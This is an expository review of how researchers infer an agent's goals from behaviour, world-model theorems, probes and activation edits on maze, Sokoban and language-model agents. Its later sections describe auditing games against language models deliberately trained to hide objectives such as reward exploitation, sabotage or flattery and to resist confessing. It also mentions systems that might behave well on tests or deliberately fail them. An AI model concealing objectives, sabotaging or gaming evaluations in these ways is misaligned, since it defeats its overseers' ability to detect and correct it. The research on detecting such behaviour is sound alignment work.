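| How often the cheese is on the right | MEG for the cheese | MEG for the right-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

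In the last row, the mouse gets the maximum score for a goal it does not have. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their measure describes behaviour in the situations the agent meets, and they suggest that changing those situations might distinguish true goals from spurious ones. They also prove that if the agent's decisions are connected to a target only through an intermediate variable, that variable scores at least as high as the target. A high score for an intermediate variable therefore cannot show that the agent values it for its own sake.

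Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They point out that if there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about behave alike. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so every policy is equally good. The mouse's goal could also be described as this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. The first two cases are less damaging if a score of zero means only that the behaviour provides no evidence, which is how MacDermott and colleagues read it. The third is a real difficulty, but it is the familiar problem of rival goals that nobody has listed. Swapping the cheese for another piece can test whether the goal is this piece or any cheese, and the result doesn't depend on the observer, although the choice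 of what to test does.

#### Discounting lack of ability

Low scores can also come from incompetence. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its abilities − random performance)

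In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%. To test its measuring, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would have built if its errors were the same size as in that test. Suppose that random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17, and the model's real ones 16.5. The model's goal-directedness (GD) is its real gain over random divided by the simulated gain, which is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

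Most of the models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

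The method depends on the separate tasks bringing out a model's full ability. It also covers only the goal in the prompt, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, so a model that takes only one measurement could be vigorously pursuing a different goal. A score of 1 doesn't rule out a proxy either, because if the proxy and the prompted goal always reward the same tower, both explain the score equally well.

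### Weak agents and untested proxies

An agent that aims at X but cannot reach it may look as though it does not aim at X. In the simplified tank, suppose that controller B, which reads the flow meter, has a heater that cannot warm the wall above 70 degrees. The stream then cools the core by varying amounts:

| Core below wall by | Core under A, which holds the wall at 65 | Core under B with the weak heater |
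|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 60 | 60 |
| 8 degrees | 57 | 60 |
| 12 degrees | 53 | 58 |

An investigator who tried only the last disturbance and counted anything but 60 as a failure would reject both controllers. A gentler disturbance shows the difference between them, and so does the heater, which B runs at its limit while A leaves the wall at 65. Discounting for ability also separates them. No controller could do better than 58 with the weak heater. If the baseline is the 53 that results from leaving the heating alone, B scores (58 − 53)/(58 − 53) = 1 and A scores 0.

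The opposite error is to conclude that an agent is aiming at X when it is aiming at a proxy that has so far required the same actions as X. More data of the same kind cannot correct this. Suppose that an agent does what its goal requires 90% of the time and the opposite otherwise, and that X and the proxy are initially equally likely to be that goal. A trial in which X and the proxy require opposite actions changes the odds by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9, and three such trials that favour the same goal change them by a factor of 729. A trial in which both require the same action does not change the odds, so after a thousand of those the two goals are still equally likely.

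The situations that best separate two goals are often the ones least familiar to the agent, and if the agent fails because it is confused, its failure reveals little about either goal. Moving the coin in CoinRun worked well because the rest of the level stayed familiar and the agent remained competent. A test can also fail to separate two goals if the agent recognizes it as a test, because both goals may then lead to the same behaviour. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goal might behave well in an evaluation, or deliberately fail one, if that served its goal.

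When inferring a controller's goal from its behaviour, it is harder to account for the controller's lack of information than for a weak heater. Controller A would heat the tank in the same way whether its goal was a particular wall temperature, or a particular core temperature with an assumed fixed difference between the two, so no experiment on its behaviour can distinguish these goals.

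## Whether the target is represented inside the agent

Behaviour alone cannot reveal the goal of controller A, which holds the tank's wall at 65 degrees. An investigator who can open the controller can look for an internal estimate, a state that tracks the core temperature and helps to set the heating. Several theorems come close to showing that reliable success guarantees such an estimate, in which case there would be no need to look for one.

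### Does success require a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System*, considered a regulator whose action, together with the state of the system it regulates, determines an outcome. They counted a regulator as more successful the lower the entropy of its outcomes. Entropy is higher the more the outcomes vary and is zero when the outcome is always the same. They assumed that each state of the system occurs with a fixed probability and that the regulator could choose its actions at random, with odds that depend on the state. Their result, the good regulator theorem, is that the simplest of the most successful regulators always takes the same action in the same state. They call this regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states.

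The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, sometimes takes an action leading to one outcome and sometimes an action leading to another. Shifting some probability toward whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy, so this regulator is not among the most successful. The most successful regulators can therefore choose at random only between actions with the same outcome. Keeping just one of those actions makes the regulator simpler and no less successful.

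Conant and Ashby point out that needlessly complicated regulators can succeed without being models. If the tank had two identical heaters and a controller tossed a coin to choose between them, the core would stay just as steady, but the choice of heater would not depend on anything in the tank. A more serious problem is that the theorem requires very little of a model. Controller C always heats at 65, so the core reaches the same temperature every time in a training room where nothing changes. C satisfies the theorem because a function that gives 65 for every state counts as a model. Entropy also does not depend on which outcome occurs, so a controller that always kept the core at 40 would count as perfectly successful.

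The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, applies to linear controllers that have to remove all lasting error in some variable despite disturbances of a known kind, such as constant ones or ones that oscillate at a certain frequency. According to the principle, if a controller has to keep doing this when the properties of the system it controls change slightly, it must receive feedback from that variable and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

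Kennaway's integrating controller contains such a copy for constant disturbances, because its output stays constant when there is no error. If the disturbance grows by 1 unit per second, the output must fall at the same rate to cancel it, and it falls only while there is an error. With a gain of 100 per second, the lasting error is 0.01 units. A second integrator would remove this error, because the output could then keep falling without one. The "model" here is a match between how the output and the disturbance change over time, not an estimate of the controlled variable. The principle also assumes that the controller's measurements determine that variable, which is in doubt for an unsensed target.

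In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) wanted a theorem with weaker assumptions. They note that *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) requires a controller that can observe the whole system it controls. Their theorem requires only that, from some starting conditions, the agent and its surroundings stay in states that an observer has labelled good. The observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them with each new input. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. Controller C has only one internal state, so it could have only one unchanging belief.

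#### Agents that can pursue many goals

A stronger conclusion is possible for agents that succeed at many different tasks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that receives its goal as an input. The goal may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random, and that the environment has finitely many states, fixed rules, and a way to reach every state from every other.

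Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an investigator can work out every such probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001.

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose that a valve opens with probability 0.3 each time the agent turns a handle. The investigator asks for ten turns and lets the agent choose between two goals, having the valve open at most r times or more than r times. The agent must indicate its choice with its first action. When r is 2, the valve opens more than r times with probability 0.62, so a good agent chooses that goal. When r is 3, the valve opens at most r times with probability 0.65, so the agent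 switches. From this switch, the investigator can tell without touching the handle that the valve opens about three times in ten.

In simulated environments with 20 states and five actions, a version of this method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only goals for the next step can choose perfectly while its choices give no information about the probabilities.

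*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of their environment, as long as δ is below 0.5. This holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. To do well at the goals in the proof, the agent only has to work out which of two goals is likelier to succeed, signal its choice with its first action, and then move at random. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it would not need to know the underlying world.

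None of these theorems shows that a particular agent represents a particular target. The tank controllers do not receive goals as inputs, so the results on general agents do not cover them. For agents that do receive goals, the investigator must already know the goal, and the method recovers how the world responds to actions. Two agents could contain equally accurate models and pursue different goals. Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem does not show whether the agent uses its model to plan. A useful model also does not have to include every variable. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that different models may represent different parts of the world, depending on what helps with prediction and decisions.

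### Reading a variable from internal activity

To find out about one agent and one variable, researchers use a probe, a simple model that they train to read the variable off the agent's internal activity. In a neural network, this activity is a long list of numbers that changes with every input. The investigator runs the agent in many situations and records the list each time, along with the true value of the variable. The simplest kind of probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

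estimate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until the estimates are as close as possible to the true values. The investigator then measures the probe's accuracy in new situations.

A flexible probe can be accurate because it has memorized the answers. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. Suppose a probe identifies which of four rooms a robot is in 90% of the time. The investigator then gives every spot on the floor a random label from 1 to 4 and trains another probe to predict the labels. If this probe reaches 85% accuracy on later visits to the same spots, the original 90% is weak evidence that the robot represents which room it is in. If it reaches only 30%, the original result is more likely to reflect something in the robot's internal activity.

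Another check is to train the probe on an untrained network with the same structure as the agent but random weights. Such a network still passes its inputs along in scrambled form, so a probe can often read something from it. If the probe does as well there as on the agent, training did not create the information, but the agent may still use it. For example, an untrained version of controller B would contain both the wall reading W and the meter reading m, and a probe could subtract one from the other to get the core temperature. The comparison would understate the importance of the trained controller's estimate, because the trained controller's heating depends on that estimate, while in the untrained version only the probe would do the subtraction. Richens and colleagues mention the general problem that a model found by probing may be in the agent, in the probe, or in the two together.

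#### Readable but not used

The main weakness of probes is that they can read a variable from an agent's activity just because it correlates with something the agent uses. Controller A uses the wall reading. In training, the core is always 5 degrees cooler than the wall, so a probe trained while the tank slowly warms up will learn to subtract 5 from the wall reading and will predict the core perfectly. When the stream speeds up, the core falls to 53 while the wall stays at 65, and the probe still gives 60. Training another probe on both flows would not help, because A's activity is the same at both. The probe's best single estimate would be 56.5, which is wrong by 3.5 degrees each time.

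The faster stream exposes the mistake because A has no information about the flow. Suppose someone connects the flow meter to A without changing how A sets the heating. A probe could then calculate W − m and get the core temperature right at every flow, but the controller would still hold the wall at 65 and let the core fall to 53. A large network may likewise carry much information that it doesn't act on. Even with an accurate probe, the investigator therefore still has to compare its readings with what the agent does, or change the internal activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

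### A language model's map and plan

Arghal and colleagues made this comparison in their study of GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that sometimes went after useless keys. They made ten grids for each combination of size, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and six wall densities. The model wrote out some reasoning before each step. It saw the whole grid, so its target was visible, unlike the core of the tank. When the researchers hid parts of the grid, it kept retracing its steps and heading for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model, had the same problem.

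To decode the agent's map, the researchers recorded its activity just before and just after the reasoning. A probe took this activity and the coordinates of one square as input, and classified the square as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Repeating this for every square produced a complete map. Using activity from before the reasoning, a probe that was a small neural network labelled about 70% of squares correctly, and reached its best result, 75.7%, on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe labelled 39.1% correctly on those grids.

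The decoded maps were blurred because the network probe often gave neighbouring squares the same label. It found 83% to 99% of goals and 72% to 100% of agents, depending on the size of the grid. When the researchers took only the most likely square for each, that square was on average less than two steps from the correct one. The probe found walls less reliably. Its overall accuracy fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, perhaps because the activity by then had more to do with the next move.

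Arghal and colleagues infer from the linear probe's poor result that the agent encodes the map non-linearly, but the comparison cannot show this. A linear probe adds a score for the activity to a score for the coordinates, so its output cannot depend on whether the two match. It would fail to locate the goal even if the activity contained the goal's coordinates as two plain numbers. They also report neither a control task nor a comparison with an untrained network. Both would be useful because the whole grid was in the prompt, and even an untrained network would preserve some of that information.

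Other probes predicted up to ten of the agent's coming moves. They had to predict all the moves at once so that they could not use their first guesses to work out the rest. The best probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning than after it, and the probe then got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Guessing at random among four directions would succeed 25% of the time for one move and 0.1% for five. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because an agent on its way to a goal rarely doubles back, and a guesser who knew that would do better. Making the probes larger did not consistently improve them, which is more convincing evidence that they were not solving the maze themselves.

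#### Whether the actions fit the decoded map

The researchers then calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's actual moves:

| Grid size | Moves that were best on the true grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
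| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column covers only moves that were wrong on the true grid. On average, 57.9% of these would have been right if the grid had matched the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. If the agent was acting on mistaken beliefs and the probe had read them correctly, the decoded map should predict its moves better than the true grid does. Instead, it predicts them slightly worse at every size. The researchers attribute this to choosing only one square each for the agent and the goal, and the fit does improve when they allow several candidates for each. But allowing more candidates also makes any move more likely to count as correct, regardless of what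 the agent believes.

The 57.9% figure also needs a baseline. In an open area, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to its goal, and in a corridor there are only two ways to go. Roughly half of the agent's mistakes could therefore count as correct moves on a map with the goal in a random place. Comparing the agent's moves with maps decoded from unrelated runs would show how much of the agreement is coincidence.

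The probes show that the agent's activity contains information about where the goal is, but not that the agent uses this information to choose its moves. Replacing the activity at one layer at a time never changed the agent's move. It would also help to probe for the position of a useless key. If its position were as easy to decode as the goal's, then being able to decode an object's position would not show that the object is the agent's goal.

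### Looking for goals in the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognizable trace inside agents. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to separate two clusters of points, and the clusters' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights, the numbers set by training, which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are multiply realizable, meaning that different networks can implement the same goal in very different ways.

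A linear classifier can miss information that a network's weights contain. Suppose that a network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another. The weights 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, as do −2 and −3, while 2 and −3 multiply it by −6, as do −2 and 3. No weighted sum of the two weights can separate the networks that multiply by 6 from those that multiply by −6, but the product of the weights can.

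The same must be true of the 1,000 networks if the two tasks required different answers. An investigator could use the weights to run each network on points from both tasks and see which points it sorted correctly. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the failure might be due to the kind of classifier they used, but they think the cause is more fundamental.

Their result suggests that a goal detector trained on the weights of some agents may not work on others. It has little bearing on the probes in the navigation study, which read a single agent's activity and were trained on that agent's own runs. The networks were also poor models of agents with goals, since they only classified points and took no actions.

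Rajcic and Søgaard object more broadly that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and this objection applies to probes too. Virgo and colleagues also leave the interpretation to the observer, but add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard cite recordings from mice in which neurons tracked the animal's progress through a task, and they argue that the mice did not need to represent the goal itself. If they are right, a probe for the goal could fail on an animal that reliably reaches it, so a failed probe does not prove that the agent lacks control of the target.

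### What a signal is about

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a frog snaps at a passing fly when a certain signal occurs in its visual system. The fly casts a small dark shape on the frog's retina, and the shape produces the signal. Since the signal occurs with both the fly and the shape, it could represent either. The distality problem is how to decide which link in such a chain a signal represents. In the tank, the chain runs from the core through the wall to the thermometer.

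One answer is that a signal is about a distant thing if it stays constant while that thing's effects on the senses change. When a person walks away, their image on an observer's retina shrinks, but they don't seem to get smaller, so whatever signal underlies this impression tracks the person's size rather than the image's. Likewise, if the frog's signal is the same for near and distant flies, in bright light and in dim, it is not about any one shape on the retina. It may still not be about flies, because a dark pellet of the same size could produce it under the same conditions. Constancy can show that a signal is about something in the world, but showing that it is about flies rather than pellets takes a separate test.

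To turn this into a probe design, an investigator trains the probe while information about the target arrives by one route, then tests it with another route without retraining it. The more capable tank controller, which reads the pump's power when the flow meter fails, is a good candidate. The stream has to vary during the probe's training, because at a constant flow the probe could not distinguish W − m from W − 5. The investigator then sets the wall temperature and the stream by hand. The table compares the true core temperature with the best available signal in each controller:

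| Condition | True core | A: W − 5 | B: W − m | Controller with pump reading: its estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall at 65, core 5 degrees cooler | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wall at 72, core 12 degrees cooler | 60 | 67 | 60 | 60 |
| Wall at 65, core 12 degrees cooler | 53 | 60 | 53 | 53 |
| Wall at 65, core 5 degrees cooler, meter reads 0 | 60 | 60 | 65 | 60 |

In the first two rows, A's signal changes with the wall, although the core is the same. In the third row, the core has cooled, but A's signal does not reflect this. B's signal follows the core as long as the meter works. Only the last controller's estimate stays accurate when the information has to come from the pump. The probe has to stay fixed, because a probe retrained after the meter failed could learn to use the pump reading directly, even if the controller did not use it.

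The same design would suit the navigation study. Arghal and colleagues suggest probing the agent with other ways of describing the grid. They could train a probe on grids drawn in symbols and test it on prompts that describe the same grids in words. If the unchanged probe still found the goal, it would be detecting something about the goal's location and not just a pattern of characters. If the probe failed, they would have to check that the agent could still find its way, since the agent might have misunderstood the description.

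Even a signal that stays constant across every route may have no effect on behaviour. If someone copied the last controller's estimating circuit into controller A and left the heating connected to the wall thermometer, the estimate would be right in every row of the table, but A would still hold the wall at 65.

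## Changing the internal signal and watching the agent

An internal intervention is a deliberate change to an agent's internal activity, made to see how it affects the agent's behaviour. An investigator can easily detect an estimate that affects nothing, like the circuit copied into controller A, because altering the estimate leaves the heating the same.

### Patching, steering and ablation

Activation patching copies activity from one run of a network into another:

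1. Run the agent in one situation and record its activity at a chosen place in the network.
2. Run it in a second situation that differs in one respect, such as the position of a goal.
3. At the chosen place, overwrite the activity with the recorded values, and let the rest of the network calculate as usual.
4. Check whether the agent now acts as it would in the first situation. If so, the copied activity carries the difference that matters.

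Steering adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the network's activity at some place. The vector can be the difference between the activity in two situations, or the weights of a probe. Multiplying the vector by a larger number changes the activity more.

Ablation removes information. The investigator sets part of the agent's internal activity to zero, or fixes it at a typical value, and measures how much worse the agent performs.

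If an agent controls a target variable through an internal estimate, altering the estimate should make the agent bring the variable to a correspondingly wrong value. The agent should then correct for outside disturbances to keep the variable near that value. Removing the estimate should stop these corrections.

In the simplified tank, suppose controller B calculates its estimate of the core temperature, W − m, as a separate number, and an investigator adds 5 to it. With the core at 60, B now calculates 65 and reduces the heating until the core reaches 55. The investigator can also bring the other two cores to 55, by adding 5 to the wall reading inside A or subtracting 5 from the heating level stored in C. The table gives the core temperature after each edit, first in training conditions and then after a disturbance. The last row shows what happens if the investigator instead holds each signal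 at its usual value.

| Situation | A: wall reading edited | B: estimate edited | C: stored heating edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Cold room | 55 | 55 | 45 |
| Faster stream | 48 | 55 | 48 |
| Cold room, signal held at its usual value | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first row shows that redirecting an agent is weak evidence by itself, since it works on all three controllers. As in the unedited tests, the cold room rules out C and the faster stream separates A from B. B now holds the core at its new temperature, while A holds the wall at a new one. In the last row, C had no correction to begin with, but A and B lose the correction that would have kept the core at 60, so their signals were causing it.

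Adding 5 to B's estimate has the same effect as subtracting 5 from its reference value, so the investigator cannot tell from the table which of the two numbers they edited. They could find out by watching the number while the core warms up, because only an estimate changes with the core. Failing to find an estimate is also inconclusive, because the version of B that holds the wall at 60 + m has no estimate of the core.

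### A maze network that could be redirected

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find and edit a goal inside a trained agent. They studied one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze.

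When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went toward the top-right corner. In about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged at some square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. One was the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, which improved the prediction even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An ideal agent would ignore straight-line distance, since only the number of steps affects how long the trip takes. The agent therefore seems to have had two goals, and to have been more likely to pursue the cheese when it looked close.

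About halfway through the network, the activity has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. The researchers inspected these grids and found eleven channels with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the activity in those channels with activity from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

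As a further check, the researchers patched eleven randomly chosen channels. They averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. For the cheese channels, the change was 1.26% with a random cheese position and 0.88% with the same position. For the random channels, it was 0.54% and 0.60%, so only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese position differed. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the difference was smaller than they would expect if the cheese channels only tracked cheese.

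The researchers could also redirect the agent without copying anything. That stage of the network has 32,768 numbers, and setting just one of them, in a single channel, to +5.5 often sent the agent toward the corresponding part of the maze. They then removed the cheese, chose each square in turn as the destination, and calculated the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking each correct step toward it. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.647 per step, the agent would take ten correct steps in a row only about 1% of the time, although it can still arrive after a few wrong ones. Destinations far from the path to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach, and putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit.

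Another edit made the agent disregard the cheese. The researchers recorded the activity with cheese in a maze, subtracted the activity in the same maze without it, and used the difference as a steering vector. Subtracting this vector greatly reduced cheese-seeking moves, but adding it had no effect. They also mapped the agent's preferred move from every open square. With the vector subtracted, this map often matched the one for a maze without cheese. The edit had removed one goal and left the other, since the agent generally still headed for the corner.

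### Plans in a box-pushing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning without a built-in model of its rules. Part of the agent's activity carries over from one move to the next, so the agent could in principle store a plan there.

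The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's internal activity than when given the picture of the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the agent abandoned some when they ran into walls.

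To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route, and its vector for the right direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size. The success rates for edits at each of the network's three layers were:

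| Layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better, but without the control, the 56.2% in the first row would look more impressive than it is. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed after an edit, and the agent followed the new plan.

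Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on an agent of the same design, using difficult levels instead of specially built ones. They made the smallest change to the activity h that raises a probe's score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here p holds the probe's weights, h·p is the probe's score, and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If h is (−1, 2) and p is (3, 4), the score is 5. With α = 30, the formula adds (30 − 5)/25 = 1 times p to h, giving (2, 6), which scores 30. If the score is already above α, the formula leaves h unchanged.

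Editing the planned direction of a box changed the box's movement accordingly in 49.3% of cases. The agent tended to avoid pushes that would trap the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate was 82.5%. The probe for the agent's own direction predicted its movements fairly well, scoring 72.3 out of 100 on a standard measure, but editing that direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% when success with any alternative direction counted.

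In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a simpler way to read the plan. They identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. A high value at a square in one of these channels generally means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased the stored values in a random 37 of the path channels, and this cut the share by 41.3%.

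Editing the path channels for boxes changed the agent's next action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the best result with probes. The researchers suggest the probes partly relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the channels that pass the chosen move to the output had the highest success rate, 99.7%. But these channels lie just before the action, so changing them would redirect the agent whether or not it had a goal.

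The 2025 study also found that the agent usually takes short routes without representing this result in its plan. Training subtracted 0.1 points per step, but the values in the path channels do not get weaker as a route gets longer. Routes grow by a few squares at each round of calculation, so a shorter one usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses competing routes. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The agent's short routes are therefore a side effect of how its plans grow, although training rewarded them.

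Researchers can also edit plans in language models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe the model's activity in words and another to turn the words back into activity. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activity, and steered the model with the difference between the two. This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. Some of the other lines were garbled, so the edit did not always produce a coherent new plan.

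### Audits of models with a planted objective

Investigators usually don't know what a language model is pursuing, so researchers test their methods on models they have trained to have a hidden objective or behaviour. Auditors who haven't been told what it is then try to find it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes these auditing games as controlled benchmarks, because the researchers know the correct answer in advance.

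Anthropic held such a game in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the game's target as a model that exploited flaws in its reward and was further trained to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found the objective. Two of the techniques from that project take the model out of its usual role. One makes it write the user's next message instead of a reply, and the other gives it plain text to continue, with no conversation. Either may bring out information that the model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant.

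Human audits are slow, and a team cannot repeat one once it knows the answer, so Anthropic replaced the teams with language model agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that can chat with the target model, analyse data and examine the target's internal activity. In one run, it guessed from the internal activity that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by testing. According to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, single investigations found the root cause 10–13% of the time, and pooling findings from several raised this to 42%.

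In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their written descriptions of internal activity to agents auditing the same kind of model. These agents found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the audited model's training data. Noqta (2026), a secondary source, reports that they succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the other agents, so most single investigations still failed.

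*AuditBench* covers many more targets. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each one in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was correct.

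With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Individual cases varied widely. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator's successes rose from 1 in 16 runs to 8 when it could see which concepts were active inside the target, but to 15 with each of two tools that used only text.

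If the correct answers are known and some of the targets are benign, researchers can also count false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a human working with an auditing agent. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign models. But the sabotaging models weren't trained to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

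Planted objectives may be easier to find than unplanned ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activity, whereas an objective acquired over long, varied training might be spread more widely. The method of planting also matters. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

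Most of these behaviours are also habits, not target variables that a model protects. A model can flatter everyone without pursuing any outcome. One of the 14 behaviours comes closer, because training encouraged the model to make users emotionally attached. An auditor could run a disturbance test in which a simulated user becomes more distant, and check whether the model does more to win the user back. *AuditBench* measures success by whether the auditor names the behaviour correctly, which does not require such a test.

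### Ways an edit can mislead

#### States the network never enters

An edit may push a network into a state it would never reach by itself, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. If an investigator set B's estimate to zero, B would calculate that the core was 60 degrees too cold and turn the heater to full power. Real networks have similar problems. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that strong edits could make the Sokoban agent move at random. In *AuditBench*, steering models toward honesty often made them report faults they did not have, which misled investigators.

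One remedy is to use values that the network itself has produced, as patching does. In its ablations, the 2025 Sokoban study erased only what a channel had carried over from earlier and let the network recalculate the channel from the current picture, which kept the activity closer to what the agent had encountered in training. Patching part of a network can still create a combination of values that never occurs naturally. This may explain some of the 11% of mazes in which the agent's move changed although the cheese was in the same place.

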